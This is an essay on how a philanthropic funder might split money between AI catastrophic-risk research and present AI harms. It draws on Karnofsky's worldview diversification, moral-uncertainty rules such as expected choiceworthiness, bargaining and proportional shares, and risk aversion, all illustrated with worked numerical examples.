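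*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that a lack of money can also be a bad sign, because other funders may know something about a cause that makes them stay away. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is encouraging only when others have bad reasons for it, but believes they often do, because society greatly undervalues future generations. Someone who shares that view will see the lack of money for extinction research as a market failure, while someone who thinks distant generations should count for little may think the amount is about right. Comparing how much is spent on each cause therefore can't settle their disagreement.

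### Differences of orders of magnitude

Karnofsky wrote that the argument holds only for worldviews with reasonably similar expected value. If one worldview points to opportunities that are orders of magnitude better, he wrote, "this likely outweighs the issue of diminishing returns". He also thought the argument made no sense for someone who gives $100,000 a year, or who is highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

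Dickens's objection relies on this limit. Using Open Philanthropy's own estimates, he calculated in 2016 that campaigns against caging hens did about a thousand times as much good per dollar as one of its criminal justice grants. Under Karnofsky's guess, that gap would justify spending almost 20,000 times as much on the hens.

Karnofsky's essay makes a similar comparison. He estimated that campaigns for hens do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best malaria charity if a year of a chicken's life matters as much as a year of a human's, but no good if chickens do not suffer in a way that matters. He thought the true ratio was unlikely to fall in the narrow range where the two were about equally good uses of money. Yet he also tended to think of the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark of expected value".

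These two claims are compatible only because Karnofsky distrusted the calculation that would turn the first into a ranking. He was unsure how to model expected value at all, and he could imagine better reasoning making any of several worldviews look best. He knew that others would bet on the far future even if the arguments for doing so had a 99% chance of being wrong, because the stakes would be so high if they were right. He described his own uncertainty as different from theirs and hard to model formally.

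So diminishing returns explain the split only after this judgement has reduced R to a modest number. Critics can reasonably say that the split depends mainly on the judgement, but they can't accuse Karnofsky of concealing it, since he published both the judgement and the limit it places on his argument.

Ten years later, his former organisation takes the same position more explicitly. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* says the argument from diminishing returns has "less force" when one worldview looks overwhelmingly stronger. It says Coefficient Giving is not in that situation, because the worldviews may have no common scale on which one could be 50,000 times better than another. A funder who accepts both a common scale and the figure of 50,000 would need some other reason to give present harms more than a token sum.

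## Moral uncertainty as a reason to split a budget

Few people are certain how much future generations count. The invented funder might think it 90% likely that only people alive today matter, which makes R equal to 4, and 10% likely that everyone who might ever live matters equally, which makes R equal to 50,000. This doubt about which moral view is right, whatever the facts may be, is called moral uncertainty. The rule that philosophers most often defend for such cases leaves almost nothing for present harms, even though moral uncertainty seems like a good reason to give something to both causes.

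### Swamping under expected choiceworthiness

The rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness treats doubt about morality like doubt about facts, such as tomorrow's weather. Each option gets a score under each moral view, called its choiceworthiness, which measures how strongly that view supports it. The decision-maker multiplies each score by their credence in the view (how probable they think it is), adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* that people should follow this rule whenever they can.

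The rule is attractive mainly because it takes account of what is at stake. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes someone who is 60% sure that eating meat is fine and 40% sure that it is as bad as cannibalism. This person only slightly prefers the taste of meat, so it seems wise to order the vegetarian dish. Under a simpler rule, where people follow whichever theory they find most probable, this person would eat the meat.

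In the worked example, work on present harms saves 200,000 people on either view, while research is worth 800,000 lives on one and ten billion on the other. The expected choiceworthiness of the research, in lives, is:

0.9 × 800,000 + 0.1 × 10 billion ≈ 1 billion

Research therefore comes out ahead by about 5,000 to 1, although the funder thinks the view behind that result is probably wrong. This is swamping, in which one view dominates a decision because the stakes are far larger under that view. A credence of one in 12,500 in the view that counts future people would double R from 4 to 8. If the funder has $2 billion and returns diminish as Karnofsky guessed, a credence of 10% in that view leaves about $10,000 for present harms.

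Karnofsky's own numbers were more extreme. In a 2018 update on how Open Philanthropy chose its causes, he wrote that he was intuitively against giving much weight to the creation of a large future population, but saw a "substantial chance (easily over 10%)" that he would change his mind. He might then believe that preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times more than a simple count of lives saved today implies. In the example, that belief would raise R from 4 to 4 trillion, and a 10% credence in it would still make research 400 billion times as good as work on present harms. Karnofsky expected that scoring every grant on one scale would put effectively all the money behind a single worldview, which he did not want.

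In *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) show that the same thing happens across much of population ethics, the study of choices that affect who will exist. They compare a person-affecting view with the Total View, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives. Suppose that everyone alive could give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being to lower the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with seven billion people in each century, the sacrifice gives up as much well-being as seven million lives contain and saves 700 million expected future lives. The Total View favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as the person-affecting view opposes it. Someone unsure which view is right should therefore make the sacrifice unless they find the person-affecting view at least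 99 times as probable as the Total View.

For a project to settle 100,000 planets, the figure is 100 million instead of 99. Greaves and Ord prove that, as the possible future population grows, the Total View or a close relative eventually overrides the other views they consider, at any credence above zero. This happens because the stakes on the other views stop growing.

Greaves and Ord accept that some readers will take this as a reason to reject the rule. Nobody should act on a minuscule credence that it is good to set cats on fire for fun. But people sensibly insure their homes, although the chance of ever making a claim may be well under 1%. They think extinction is more like the insurance case, because an honest inquirer should give the Total View a credence of at least 1% or so. This is a good argument for paying a premium to protect future generations, but a weaker one for giving them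 everything, since a premium takes only a small part of a household's income and the sacrifice in Greaves and Ord's example is only 0.1% of well-being.

### Whether moral views share a scale

The 5,000-to-1 result assumes that saving someone alive today has the same value on both views. Karnofsky shows how much can depend on such an assumption by comparing humans with chickens. On one view, a chicken matters at least 1% as much as a human, and on another, chickens do not matter at all. Suppose a funder gives the first view 10% credence.

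If the funder measures everything in human lives, a chicken is worth at least 0.1% of a human in expectation. Campaigns can spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar, so chickens probably get most of the money. But the funder could also measure in chicken lives. A human is worth at most 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number on the other, so the average is astronomical too, and humans get the money. The two calculations use the same beliefs but lead to opposite conclusions. Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing it.

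The choice of unit matters in the AI example too. Suppose that the two views agree on the value of the research instead of the value of saving people today. Work on present harms is then worth a quarter as much as research on one view and a 50,000th as much on the other:

0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/50,000 ≈ 0.225

Research's advantage falls to 4.4 to 1. It still comes first because it ranks higher under both views, but with a $2 billion budget and diminishing returns, present harms get $212 million instead of $10,000.

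For these two views, the original unit is easier to defend. Greaves and Ord describe a natural way to compare theories that agree about what makes a life go well and disagree only about whose lives count, which is to give an existing person's well-being the same value in both. The ratio of 4.4 requires the much stranger assumption that people who care about future generations care 12,500 times less about a person alive today than other people do.

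The claim that worldviews share no scale is more plausible when they disagree about more than whose lives count. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview diversification* contrasts a worldview that values reciprocity and social bonds with one that adds up welfare over millions of years. If a government falsely accuses someone of fraud, that person has a complaint about unfair treatment, and it is hard to say how many future lives would outweigh it. Coefficient Giving therefore generally divides its money by how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". This contradicts step 1 of the critics' argument. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its position is contested, and says it might act differently if it came to believe that one worldview overwhelmingly dominated.

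Karnofsky adds that using an expected-value calculation to judge whether to trust such calculations begs the question. Some people reject longtermism because they distrust speculation about the far future, which they believe has a poor record. If a funder assigned that distrust a probability and included it in an expected-value calculation, the far-future numbers would outweigh it.

### Equal scales

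Some philosophers keep the weighted average but stop any view from gaining influence just because its scores are larger. One method rescales each view's scores so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for every view. When the hypothetical funder divides $2 billion this way, the view that counts future people has only a tenth of the influence, matching the funder's credence in it. The combined R falls to about 4.4, and present harms get $216 million.

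A weakness of this method is that adding a hopeless option can change which of the other options it recommends. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a grantmaker, Abdullah, who is unsure whether animals matter. He has applications for cash transfers to poor people, leaflets promoting veganism, and the eradication of a disease. A fourth applicant wants to inject rats with random chemicals to study migraine. That project is terrible if animals matter and does no better than the leaflets if they don't, so it should not affect the choice among the others. But it widens the gap between best and worst on the view that counts animals, so the method shrinks every other difference on that view. With equal credence in the two views and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's figures, the method recommends disease eradication before the rat project is added and cash transfers afterwards. They suggest avoiding this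 problem by leaving such hopeless options out when setting the scales.

Putting moral views on equal scales also does not guarantee a split budget. If every dollar does as much good as the last, the weighted average is highest when all the money goes to one cause. The rule keeps a view from dominating just because its stakes are larger, but the cause favored by the views with more credence can still receive the whole budget.

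### A parliament of moral views

Both of the funder's views rank research first, so they hardly test a rule for settling conflicts. Suppose instead that the funder has 10% credence in the view that counts future people, 60% in the view that counts only present people, and 30% in a view that gives priority to people whom institutions are wronging now. On this third view, work on present harms does four times as much good as research. The budget is $1 billion and returns are constant. The funder would give the whole budget to research under both expected choiceworthiness and equal scales.

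In a moral parliament, which Bostrom first suggested in 2006, each view sends delegates to an imaginary assembly in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) let the delegates negotiate and then vote. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, so that a majority cannot simply ignore everyone else.

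The funder's parliament might have 100 delegates, of whom 70 want to fund research and 30 want to fund work on present harms. If they reach no deal, there is a 30% chance that the entire $1 billion goes to present harms. They could instead agree in advance to give present harms a guaranteed $300 million, which every delegate would value as much as that gamble.

### Bargaining between views

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the voting with bargaining. They treat the views as parties to a negotiation and apply a method that the mathematician John Nash devised for negotiations between people. The method needs a starting point, which is the outcome if the views fail to agree. One candidate gives each view the worst result it could get from the available options. For each possible division of the money, the funder works out how much every view gains over the starting point, raises each gain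 to the power of the credence in that view, and multiplies the results. The best division is the one with the largest product.

If s is the share of the budget that goes to research, two of the views gain in proportion to s and the third gains in proportion to 1 − s. Apart from a constant, the product is:

s^0.1 × s^0.6 × (1 − s)^0.3 = s^0.7 × (1 − s)^0.3

The product is largest when s is 0.7, so present harms get $300 million. The enormous stakes on the view that future people count multiply the product by the same constant for every value of s, so their size does not affect the split.

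Bargaining does not always prevent swamping, because the result depends on what happens if there is no agreement. If that outcome would be disastrous according to a high-credence view but only slightly bad according to a low-credence one, a negotiator for the low-credence view can hold out for almost everything that view recommends.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have two further doubts about bargaining. It treats a 70–30 split as no better than a lottery that gives research a 70% chance of the whole budget, but most people who want to split their donations would not be equally happy to gamble them. The result also depends on how many decisions the bargain covers. In their example, Jenny has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must choose between funding the homeless and reducing extinction risk, and also between killing one person and letting two die. If she settles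 each choice separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she settles them together, she should follow utilitarianism on the money, which matters more on that view, and common-sense morality on the killing, which it forbids. A funder that bargained over all its conduct at once might likewise give its whole AI budget to research and make concessions to the other view elsewhere.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness in their 2019 draft. The published article, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), concludes only that bargaining is neither obviously better nor clearly worse.

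### Shares in proportion to credence

The simplest way to split a budget is to give each moral view a share equal to the donor's credence in it. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a proposal that a donor torn between global health and future generations give 60% of her earnings to health charities. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find such a split intuitively right but note that maximizing expected choiceworthiness almost never recommends it. Under that rule, a donor with 60% credence that deworming is five times as good as soup kitchens, and 40% credence in the reverse, would give every dollar to deworming.

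Kaczmarek and colleagues defend proportional shares by imagining a marketplace in which each view owns its share, spends it as it likes, and trades with other views only when both gain. In their example, Jane is equally torn between a theory that favors creating more people and a theory that opposes all births. If the first pays for fertility treatment and the second for contraception, their efforts cancel out. Malaria nets have some value under both theories, so the two agree to spend all the money on those. Independent audits of AI systems could be a similar compromise, because they might reduce both present and catastrophic harms.

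The table compares the rules in both versions of the example. The version with two views uses Karnofsky's guess about diminishing returns.

| Rule | Two views, $2 billion, diminishing returns | Three views, $1 billion, constant returns |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | $10,000 | Nothing |
| Equal scales | $216 million | Nothing |
| Parliament without a deal | 90% chance of $242 million | 30% chance of $1 billion |
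| Bargaining | $215 million | $300 million |
| Proportional shares | $242 million | $300 million |

*Money for present harms under each rule.*

With two views, the split comes from diminishing returns on research, not from moral uncertainty. Even a funder certain that only present people count would give present harms $242 million. The other rules only prevent most of that money from being moved because of a view with 10% credence. If returns were constant, both views would favor spending everything on research, and present harms would get nothing under any rule in the table. With three views, bargaining and proportional shares do produce a split, because one view ranks present harms first.

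### Chappell's argument from human error

A funder can use proportional shares without denying that a common scale exists. In *The train to crazy town*, the philosopher Chappell allows that maximizing expected choiceworthiness may suit ideal agents, but thinks it is too risky for humans. People often miss the flaw in a plausible chain of reasoning, and under that rule a single mistaken number can determine where the whole budget goes. He recommends imagining a team of subagents, one for each credible worldview, and giving each a share of the money roughly proportional to its worldview's credibility.

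If the hypothetical funder's estimate of 100 trillion future people is nonsense, the funder has misdirected at most $100 million of its $1 billion by relying on it. Chappell thinks splitting the budget also protects against the opposite mistake of ignoring every strange-sounding cause. Conventional moral opinion once accepted slavery, so a funder who ignored all such causes might miss a moral disaster of its own time.

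Chappell's example of what to avoid is a prominent longtermist who said he would accept a 49% chance of destroying the world for a 51% chance of doubling its value, and who later went to prison after gambling with customers' deposits. Chappell still welcomes speculation about the far future when it adds causes to the list, but he distrusts it when it is used to justify staking everything on one of them.

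This is the most useful defence for a funder who accepts the figure of 50,000. The funder can say that research has the highest expected value by its best calculation, but that it does not trust its calculations enough to base its whole budget on them. It can hold this position sincerely, just as people who know they misjudge distances at night drive more slowly than their own estimates would justify.

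Chappell admits that his method is not optimal and that the shares are partly arbitrary. He also allows a donor to give everything to one neglected cause, because he cares most about how society as a whole divides its resources. A funder who thought that governments and charities already did enough about present AI harms could therefore accept his argument and spend its whole budget on catastrophic risk.

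### Rules chosen for their results

A critic may suspect that funders adopt these rules because they like the answers. The philosophers openly work backwards from the results they want. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that the task in choosing a starting point for the bargaining is to find one that gives satisfactory results, and *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises expected choiceworthiness and proposes alternatives designed not to be fanatical.

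Working backwards is normal in philosophy, where people test a general principle against cases they feel sure about. Some of the rules also have advantages unrelated to charity budgets. Bargaining, for instance, does not require comparing the units of different theories. Working backwards is more suspect when a funder uses a rule only where it likes the outcome.

Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who has almost no faith in a religion but accepts that, if it were true, saving a soul would be astronomically more valuable than saving a life. Under expected choiceworthiness, all the donor's money might go to missionaries. Splitting the money in proportion to credence is less drastic, but a hypothetical funder with $1 billion and 1% credence in the religion would still owe the missionaries $10 million. Few foundations would pay this, and they could answer that the religion is not credible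 enough to deserve a share. Chappell says this kind of decision requires judgement because he has no formula for it. But a funder who can exclude views by judgement has considerable control over the result.

Karnofsky did not claim to have a neat rule either. He called an equal split between two worldviews "blunt and unprincipled" but a useful starting point. He wanted each worldview's share to reflect its credence and, to some extent, its stakes. If a worldview with 20% credence offered opportunities a thousand times as good as its rival's, he saw an argument for giving it more than 20% of the money. It is unclear how much more, and Chappell doubts that anyone can take account of stakes without letting the higher-stakes worldview swamp the other again.

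### How to count the views

Shares also depend on what counts as a separate view. Newberry and Ord give an example that counts against the rule of following one's favourite theory. Someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions of it, and 10% credence in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism has only 9%, so under the rule this person would follow egoism.

Equal shares have a similar problem, because the split depends on how the worldviews are counted. Karnofsky considered four worldviews. Two focused on the long term and two on the near term, and one in each pair counted animals. If all four got equal shares, long-term work would receive half the money. But he thought the two long-term worldviews would fund nearly the same things and could count as one, which would reduce their share to a third.

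Splitting the budget in proportion to credence avoids this problem, because a view with 60% credence receives as much as two identical views with 30% each would receive together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that their version of bargaining has the same advantage.

A harder problem is that a worldview, as Karnofsky defines it, mixes moral beliefs with beliefs about facts and methods. Suppose the invented funder gives 90% credence to the view that only present people count, but thinks there is an even chance that research is only a tenth as effective as it hoped. R is then either 4 or 0.4. If the funder treats this as doubt about facts, it averages R to 2.2, and with constant returns all the money goes to research. If it treats confidence in research and doubt about it as two worldviews with 45% credence each, $450 million is allocated to the doubtful worldview and goes to present harms.

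The philosophers' rules would lead to the first answer, because they apply only to moral disagreements and leave factual doubts to expected-value calculations. A foundation that divides money among broader worldviews could defend either answer. Outsiders therefore need to know how it drew the boundaries between worldviews, and whether it did so before seeing how each choice would affect the budget.

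### What a present-focused view would fund

Giving a share of the budget to people who care only about the present does not guarantee money for present AI harms. At R = 4, such people would still put research first. Karnofsky also noted in 2018 that a concern for present people alone might justify some work on global catastrophes. A funder who expects dangerous AI soon could therefore end up paying for the same research from both its short-term and long-term budgets.

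Malaria prevention also competes for this money. The example generously assumes that work on present AI harms saves a life for every $5,000 spent. If the figure were $50,000, then even under a worldview concerned only with helping as many living people as possible, any money not spent on research would go to bed nets, and none would go to helping victims of a biased algorithm.

They would need a worldview that ranks their problem above both extinction and malaria, perhaps because it treats injustice by public institutions as especially urgent. *Worldview diversification* lists the four worldviews that guide Coefficient Giving: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and concern for animals. None of them gives special priority to injustice. Under global health and wellbeing, a proposal to help people an algorithm had wrongly accused of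 fraud would have to compete with grants to fight malaria and lead poisoning.

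## Portfolio reasoning and separate budgets for separate worldviews

Dividing a budget among worldviews resembles diversifying an investment portfolio, but investors diversify for a reason that most philanthropists lack. Someone who bets all their savings on a fair coin toss has as much money on average as someone who keeps them in the bank, but losing everything would hurt far more than doubling it would help. When a funder saves lives, the second thousand people saved matter as much as the first. Karnofsky argues in *Worldview Diversification (2016)* that nothing comparable to bankruptcy happens to a funder that fails to do any good. Open Philanthropy therefore aimed to be risk neutral, and Coefficient Giving still holds in *Worldview diversification* that philanthropists can take bigger risks than investors.

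In the invented example, suppose that only present people count and every dollar does as much good as the last. Moving half of the $1 billion from research to present harms would lower expected lives saved from 800,000 to 500,000. The result would be less variable, but a risk-neutral funder gives no weight to that.

A foundation can still ruin its reputation. In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021), Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, described the organisation as a bet that careful, quantitative philanthropy could work. If it put everything into one cause where success is hard to see, it might look like a failure and discredit the idea. Even a risk-neutral funder should take this into account, because a damaged reputation would reduce the good that the funder and its imitators could do later.

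### Aversion to risk and ambiguity

Some philosophers think that a donor may reasonably be averse to risk. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) explains one way to model this, using the example of a trip to the beach that is worth 2 in cold weather (20% likely), 3 in warm (40%) and 6 in hot (40%). The visitor is certain of at least 2, has an 80% chance of 1 more, and has a 40% chance of another 3, so the expected value is 2 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 4. A risk-averse visitor gives the uncertain gains less weight than their probabilities. If the visitor squares the probabilities, for example, the trip is worth only 2 + 0.64 + 0.48 = 3.12.

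The effect of risk aversion on a funder depends on which risk it dislikes. In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), Laura Duffy separates a dislike of bad states of the world from a dislike of making no difference. The table applies both to the invented example by squaring probabilities, and assumes a 10% risk of extinction without the research. The last column also assumes that if humanity avoids extinction, it has a 0.1% chance of a billion-year future with 10¹⁷ lives, and ignores shorter futures.

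| What the funder dislikes | R, present people only | R, with the long future |
|---|---|---|
| Neither risk | 4 | 50,000 |
| Bad states of the world | 7 | About 100 |
| Making no difference | 0.0004 | 0.005 |

A funder who dislikes making no difference can give less weight to unlikely successes by squaring their probability. If the research has a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing extinction, squaring gives one in 100 million, so saving eight billion people counts for only 80 lives, against 200,000 for work on present harms. The long future adds 1,000 lives, because the chance that the research prevents extinction and humanity then lasts a billion years is one in ten million before squaring.

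A funder who fears bad states of the world has more reason to prevent extinction, so R rises from 4 to 7 when only present people count. But this funder also gives less weight to unlikely good outcomes, so R falls from 50,000 to about 100 when a billion-year future counts. Buchak makes the same distinction between existential "insurance", which makes a disaster less likely, and an existential "lottery ticket", which makes something wonderful more likely. If both have the same expected value as a programme with a small, certain benefit, a risk-averse donor ranks the insurance first, the certain benefit second and the lottery ticket last.

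Rethink Priorities found the same dependence in a larger model, which compared existential-risk projects with bed nets and animal welfare. A risk-neutral donor would choose a gamble on saving 1,000 people over saving ten for certain if the chance of success exceeded 1%. In one of Duffy's models, a donor who required at least a 3% chance to take that gamble would fund none of the existential-risk projects, partly because they might backfire. But when Duffy modelled a donor who gave extra weight to avoiding bad states of the world, projects with long-lasting effects stayed far ahead of bed nets. If the donor also gave much more weight to pessimistic estimates, the riskier of these projects became worse than doing nothing, while the more conservative one stayed well ahead of bed nets. Campaigns against caging hens did well under nearly every model. Many of the inputs are guesses, the models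 leave out diminishing returns, and none of the projects addresses present AI harms.

Risk aversion can also favour splitting a budget. Buchak imagines a donor with $200 and two charities, each of which does either one or two units of good per $100. If both outcomes are equally likely for each charity and the charities' results are independent, the expected value is 3 units however the donor divides the money. A donor who squares probabilities values giving everything to one charity at 2.5 and splitting the money at 2.625. But Buchak adds that if one charity's results vary far more than the other's, a risk-averse donor may prefer to give everything to the steadier one. The funder faces this kind of choice, so if it dislikes making no difference and returns are constant, it should give the whole $1 billion to present harms.

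Buchak treats ambiguity aversion, the dislike of gambles with unknown probabilities, separately. Suppose the research might either do nothing or cut extinction risk by 0.02 percentage points, and nobody knows how likely either result is. A funder who gives the pessimistic estimate three-quarters of the weight would value the research at 400,000 present lives, so R is 2. If the research might instead cut the risk by 0.03 points or raise it by 0.01, perhaps because it also helps companies build more powerful systems, the same funder would value it at zero.

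These attitudes could lead a sincere funder to favour present harms, but they seldom explain why it would fund both causes. They also can't explain Open Philanthropy's choices, since it aims to be risk neutral. Rethink Priorities uses them more cautiously: it still calculates expected value, but also applies risk-averse rules to find options that do well under several theories.

### Keeping options open and learning from results

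Karnofsky's other reasons for working on several causes do not require risk aversion. One is that a funder's views may change. Hiring staff and learning a field take years, so a foundation that has worked only on AI safety can't quickly become good at funding anything else. Karnofsky thought that in ten years a different worldview might look by far the strongest, and that Open Philanthropy would then be glad to have staff who already knew the relevant causes.

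This is a good reason to keep a small team in each field, but a weaker reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars there, because a few experienced people and a modest budget would preserve most of the option.

Some causes also show results sooner than others. Alexander Berger, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, gave examples in 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing* (2021). Money for campaigns against caging hens grew more than tenfold because donors could see the early campaigns succeed. Randomised trials can show that a new insecticide makes bed nets 20% more effective. If the US prison population had grown after five years of grants for criminal justice reform, Open Philanthropy would have had reason to doubt the programme. Berger suspected that a lack of feedback is a bigger disadvantage than people naively expect, though he accepted that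 longtermists can at least see whether they are making intellectual progress.

Feedback also helps a funder assess its own judgement. If each of ten causes has a one-in-five chance of a visible success, a funder that supports all ten has an 89% chance of seeing at least one. Seeing none would be a warning. A funder that works only on preventing extinction may never learn whether its judgement was good. Karnofsky admitted that this benefit is limited, because an organisation uses similar reasoning in all its causes and may make the same mistake in each.

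Work on present AI harms could provide some of this feedback. A funder could see whether an audit led a company to change its hiring software, and learn something about whether audits of more dangerous systems would work. But it could learn about philanthropy in general from grants for malaria and hen welfare, as Open Philanthropy did, without funding work on present AI harms.

Karnofsky also expected diversity to make Open Philanthropy useful to more donors and more interesting to work for, though he said that morale alone would not justify the policy.

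### An agreement made before anyone is rich

Karnofsky also offers an ethical argument adapted from the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". If people with different values negotiated before knowing who would be rich, they might agree that whoever ended up with far more money than the others should put some of it into the causes each of them cares about most, until returns diminish.

Suppose ten people favour ten different causes, and one of the people, chosen at random, will inherit a fortune. Under Karnofsky's guess about diminishing returns, the whole fortune does twice as much good for a cause as a tenth of it. If a tenth does one unit of good, then without an agreement each person has a one-in-ten chance of two units for their cause, an average of 0.2. If they agree to divide the fortune equally, each is sure of one unit. Before the draw, everyone expects to gain from the agreement,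 although the heir will end up with half as much good by their own standard as they would have had without it.

The size of R doesn't matter here, because each person measures success by their own standard. The agreement is just as attractive even if one of them thinks their cause is 50,000 times as important as the rest. But its appeal does depend on diminishing returns within each cause. If returns were constant, the whole fortune would do ten units of good, and a one-in-ten chance of that would be worth the same as the certain unit.

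A person who cares most about injustice by public institutions could join such an agreement and secure money for victims of a biased algorithm. In practice, the funder decides which worldviews to include. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy excluded some, such as the view that charity begins at home. She felt drawn to a worldview focused on improving democracy and civic institutions, partly because of videos of police brutality during the George Floyd protests, but thought it should "probably" stay out. She added that Open Philanthropy spent little on human rights or freedom of speech. Such a worldview might well have prioritized people whom a government algorithm had wrongly accused.

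The imaginary parties might also agree to give more money to whichever worldview turned out to have surprisingly good opportunities. For example, longtermists might get more if the risk of a permanent collapse of civilisation in the next century proved higher than some agreed level, and less if it proved low. Karnofsky called these deals "fairness agreements" in a 2018 update for Open Philanthropy.

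It is hard to decide what counts as surprising. Cotra observed that the answer depends on what the parties are assumed to know when they bargain. If they had bargained at the beginning of time, without knowing the size of the universe, longtermists would have traded away nearly all their influence in smaller universes for more in the largest. Under that agreement, they might deserve almost nothing in this one. If the parties had bargained in the nineteenth century, those who cared most about global poverty might have chosen to receive more of their money in the 1960s. Cotra suggested letting these agreements determine only about a quarter of the budget.

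Karnofsky expected the agreement between worldviews to favour long-term work. He thought that if Open Philanthropy was right about how soon AI would transform the world, this was an unusually good time to influence the distant future. So although the agreement guarantees some money for present causes, it can also move money away from them.

### Outstanding opportunities

The 2018 update also included what Karnofsky called the "outlier opportunities" principle. Under this principle, a funder should take an opportunity to do an unusually large amount of good according to one plausible worldview if the sacrifice is modest and ordinary according to another.

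In Karnofsky's hypothetical example, a funder plans to spend $100 million on campaigns for hens. By its usual calculation, each dollar spent on them does as much good as five extra years of human life. The funder then learns of a neglected treatment for a rare disease that would provide two million years of human life for $1 million, or two years per dollar. The treatment is about 1,000 times as cost-effective as the best ordinary charity for people but less than half as cost-effective as the hen campaigns. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment anyway.

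An equivalent opportunity for the hypothetical AI funder would be a $1 million project that saved 200,000 people from present AI harms, as many as the funder's usual work would save for $1 billion. The funder would still reject the project if it used a single ranking, because $1 million of research is worth ten million expected future lives by the longtermist calculation. It would accept the project under the outlier principle, because the project uses only a thousandth of the budget.

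Few opportunities are that good. But Karnofsky suggested that the first money spent under any worldview might count as an outlier, because it pays for staff who can find the best grants and advise other donors. That would justify a small programme on present AI harms, provided the funder thought a worldview favouring such work was plausible.

### The 2018 plan for separate budgets

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had no detailed method for dividing money among worldviews. It roughly compared the value of grants with that of giving cash to poor people, and generally kept funding each cause until returns fell sharply. In the 2018 update, Karnofsky proposed dividing the money into "buckets", each with its own standard. Staff would approve a longtermist grant if it was better, by longtermist criteria, than the last grant that bucket would otherwise make, without having to compare it with bed nets.

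Karnofsky expected the longtermist buckets to receive at least half of all available money, mostly to reduce global catastrophic risks. Another 10% or so would go to "straightforward charity", which helps the less fortunate in ways that need no exotic or speculative reasoning. In the near future, this share would go to the charities GiveWell recommends. He also expected to recommend at least $50 million a year each for scientific research and policy work, and a substantial but unspecified amount for farm animals. He warned that any of these figures could easily change.

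If the other buckets sent less than 10% of the money to straightforward charity, Open Philanthropy would probably make up the difference. Half of that 10% was a fixed part of each year's giving, and GiveWell could advise on when to spend the rest. Under this plan, Open Philanthropy recommended $75 million for GiveWell's top charities in 2017.

With separate budgets, a funder can accept that R is 50,000 and still pay for work on present harms, because the funder does not use R to set each budget's share. This answers step 3 of the critics' argument, in which the funder spends all its money according to one ranking. The argument still applies within the longtermist budget, however. Cotra said in an interview that, under the longtermist worldview, the next dollar would never go to people alive today, because the future is at least ten billion times larger than the present. Even saving the money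 for a later opportunity would look better. On her account, diminishing returns explain why longtermists fund both AI safety and pandemic preparedness, but not why they would fund malaria nets.

The separation also prevents surplus money from moving automatically to present causes. Berger told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that the longtermist team was spending well below its budget because it did not know where to put the money. The team could keep the surplus for later, whereas some of it might have gone to GiveWell's charities under a single ranking that ignored distant generations.

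### The worldviews since 2018

By 2021, according to Cotra, the organisation was moving from three main worldviews towards perhaps 10 or 20 smaller buckets. Staff would estimate each bucket's value for money in its own units, then argue about less measurable qualities, such as how quickly they would see results and how easily they could fool themselves. Improving vaccine manufacturing does better on those qualities than paying newcomers to retrain for AI safety research, although both might serve the long term.

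Coefficient Giving now uses four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and concern for animals. *Worldview diversification* gives no percentages for them and no guaranteed minimum for straightforward charity. Donors can support a single fund, so the overall split depends partly on their choices.

Chappell had earlier proposed redrawing the older buckets. He thought the bucket for present-day humans lacked a good philosophical basis, because a worldview that counts only present suffering has no obvious reason to leave out animals. His replacements were "pure suffering reduction", "reliable global capacity growth" and "high-impact long-shots". Animal welfare would belong to suffering reduction and existential risk to long-shots. Global health would belong to capacity growth, because healthier people do more for everyone else,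 including later generations.

This division would depend on how far a funder trusts speculative calculations, not on whether future people or animals count. It resembles Cotra's description of her near-term colleagues, who mostly cared about future generations but distrusted the argument that existential risk should crowd out everything else. But a funder who took capacity growth literally might prefer to help people likely to be productive rather than those in the deepest poverty.

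The proposal would not guarantee funding to address present AI harms either. Compensating people falsely accused of fraud might count as capacity growth if it kept families healthy and in work, but it would then compete with malaria nets for funding. If it counted as suffering reduction instead, it would compete with hen welfare campaigns.

### Straightforward charity as a signal

Karnofsky's reasons for setting money aside also matter to the charge of insincerity. In the 2018 update, he admitted that he had no fully satisfying explanation of why straightforward charity was important. He wrote that he would fall short of his own moral standards if he gave away billions and almost none of it went to proven ways of helping the less fortunate. He also saw some appeal in explaining its importance as "clear, costly, credible signaling of the right values". He said that a version of himself who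 had thought less about AI would instinctively distrust a funder without such an allocation.

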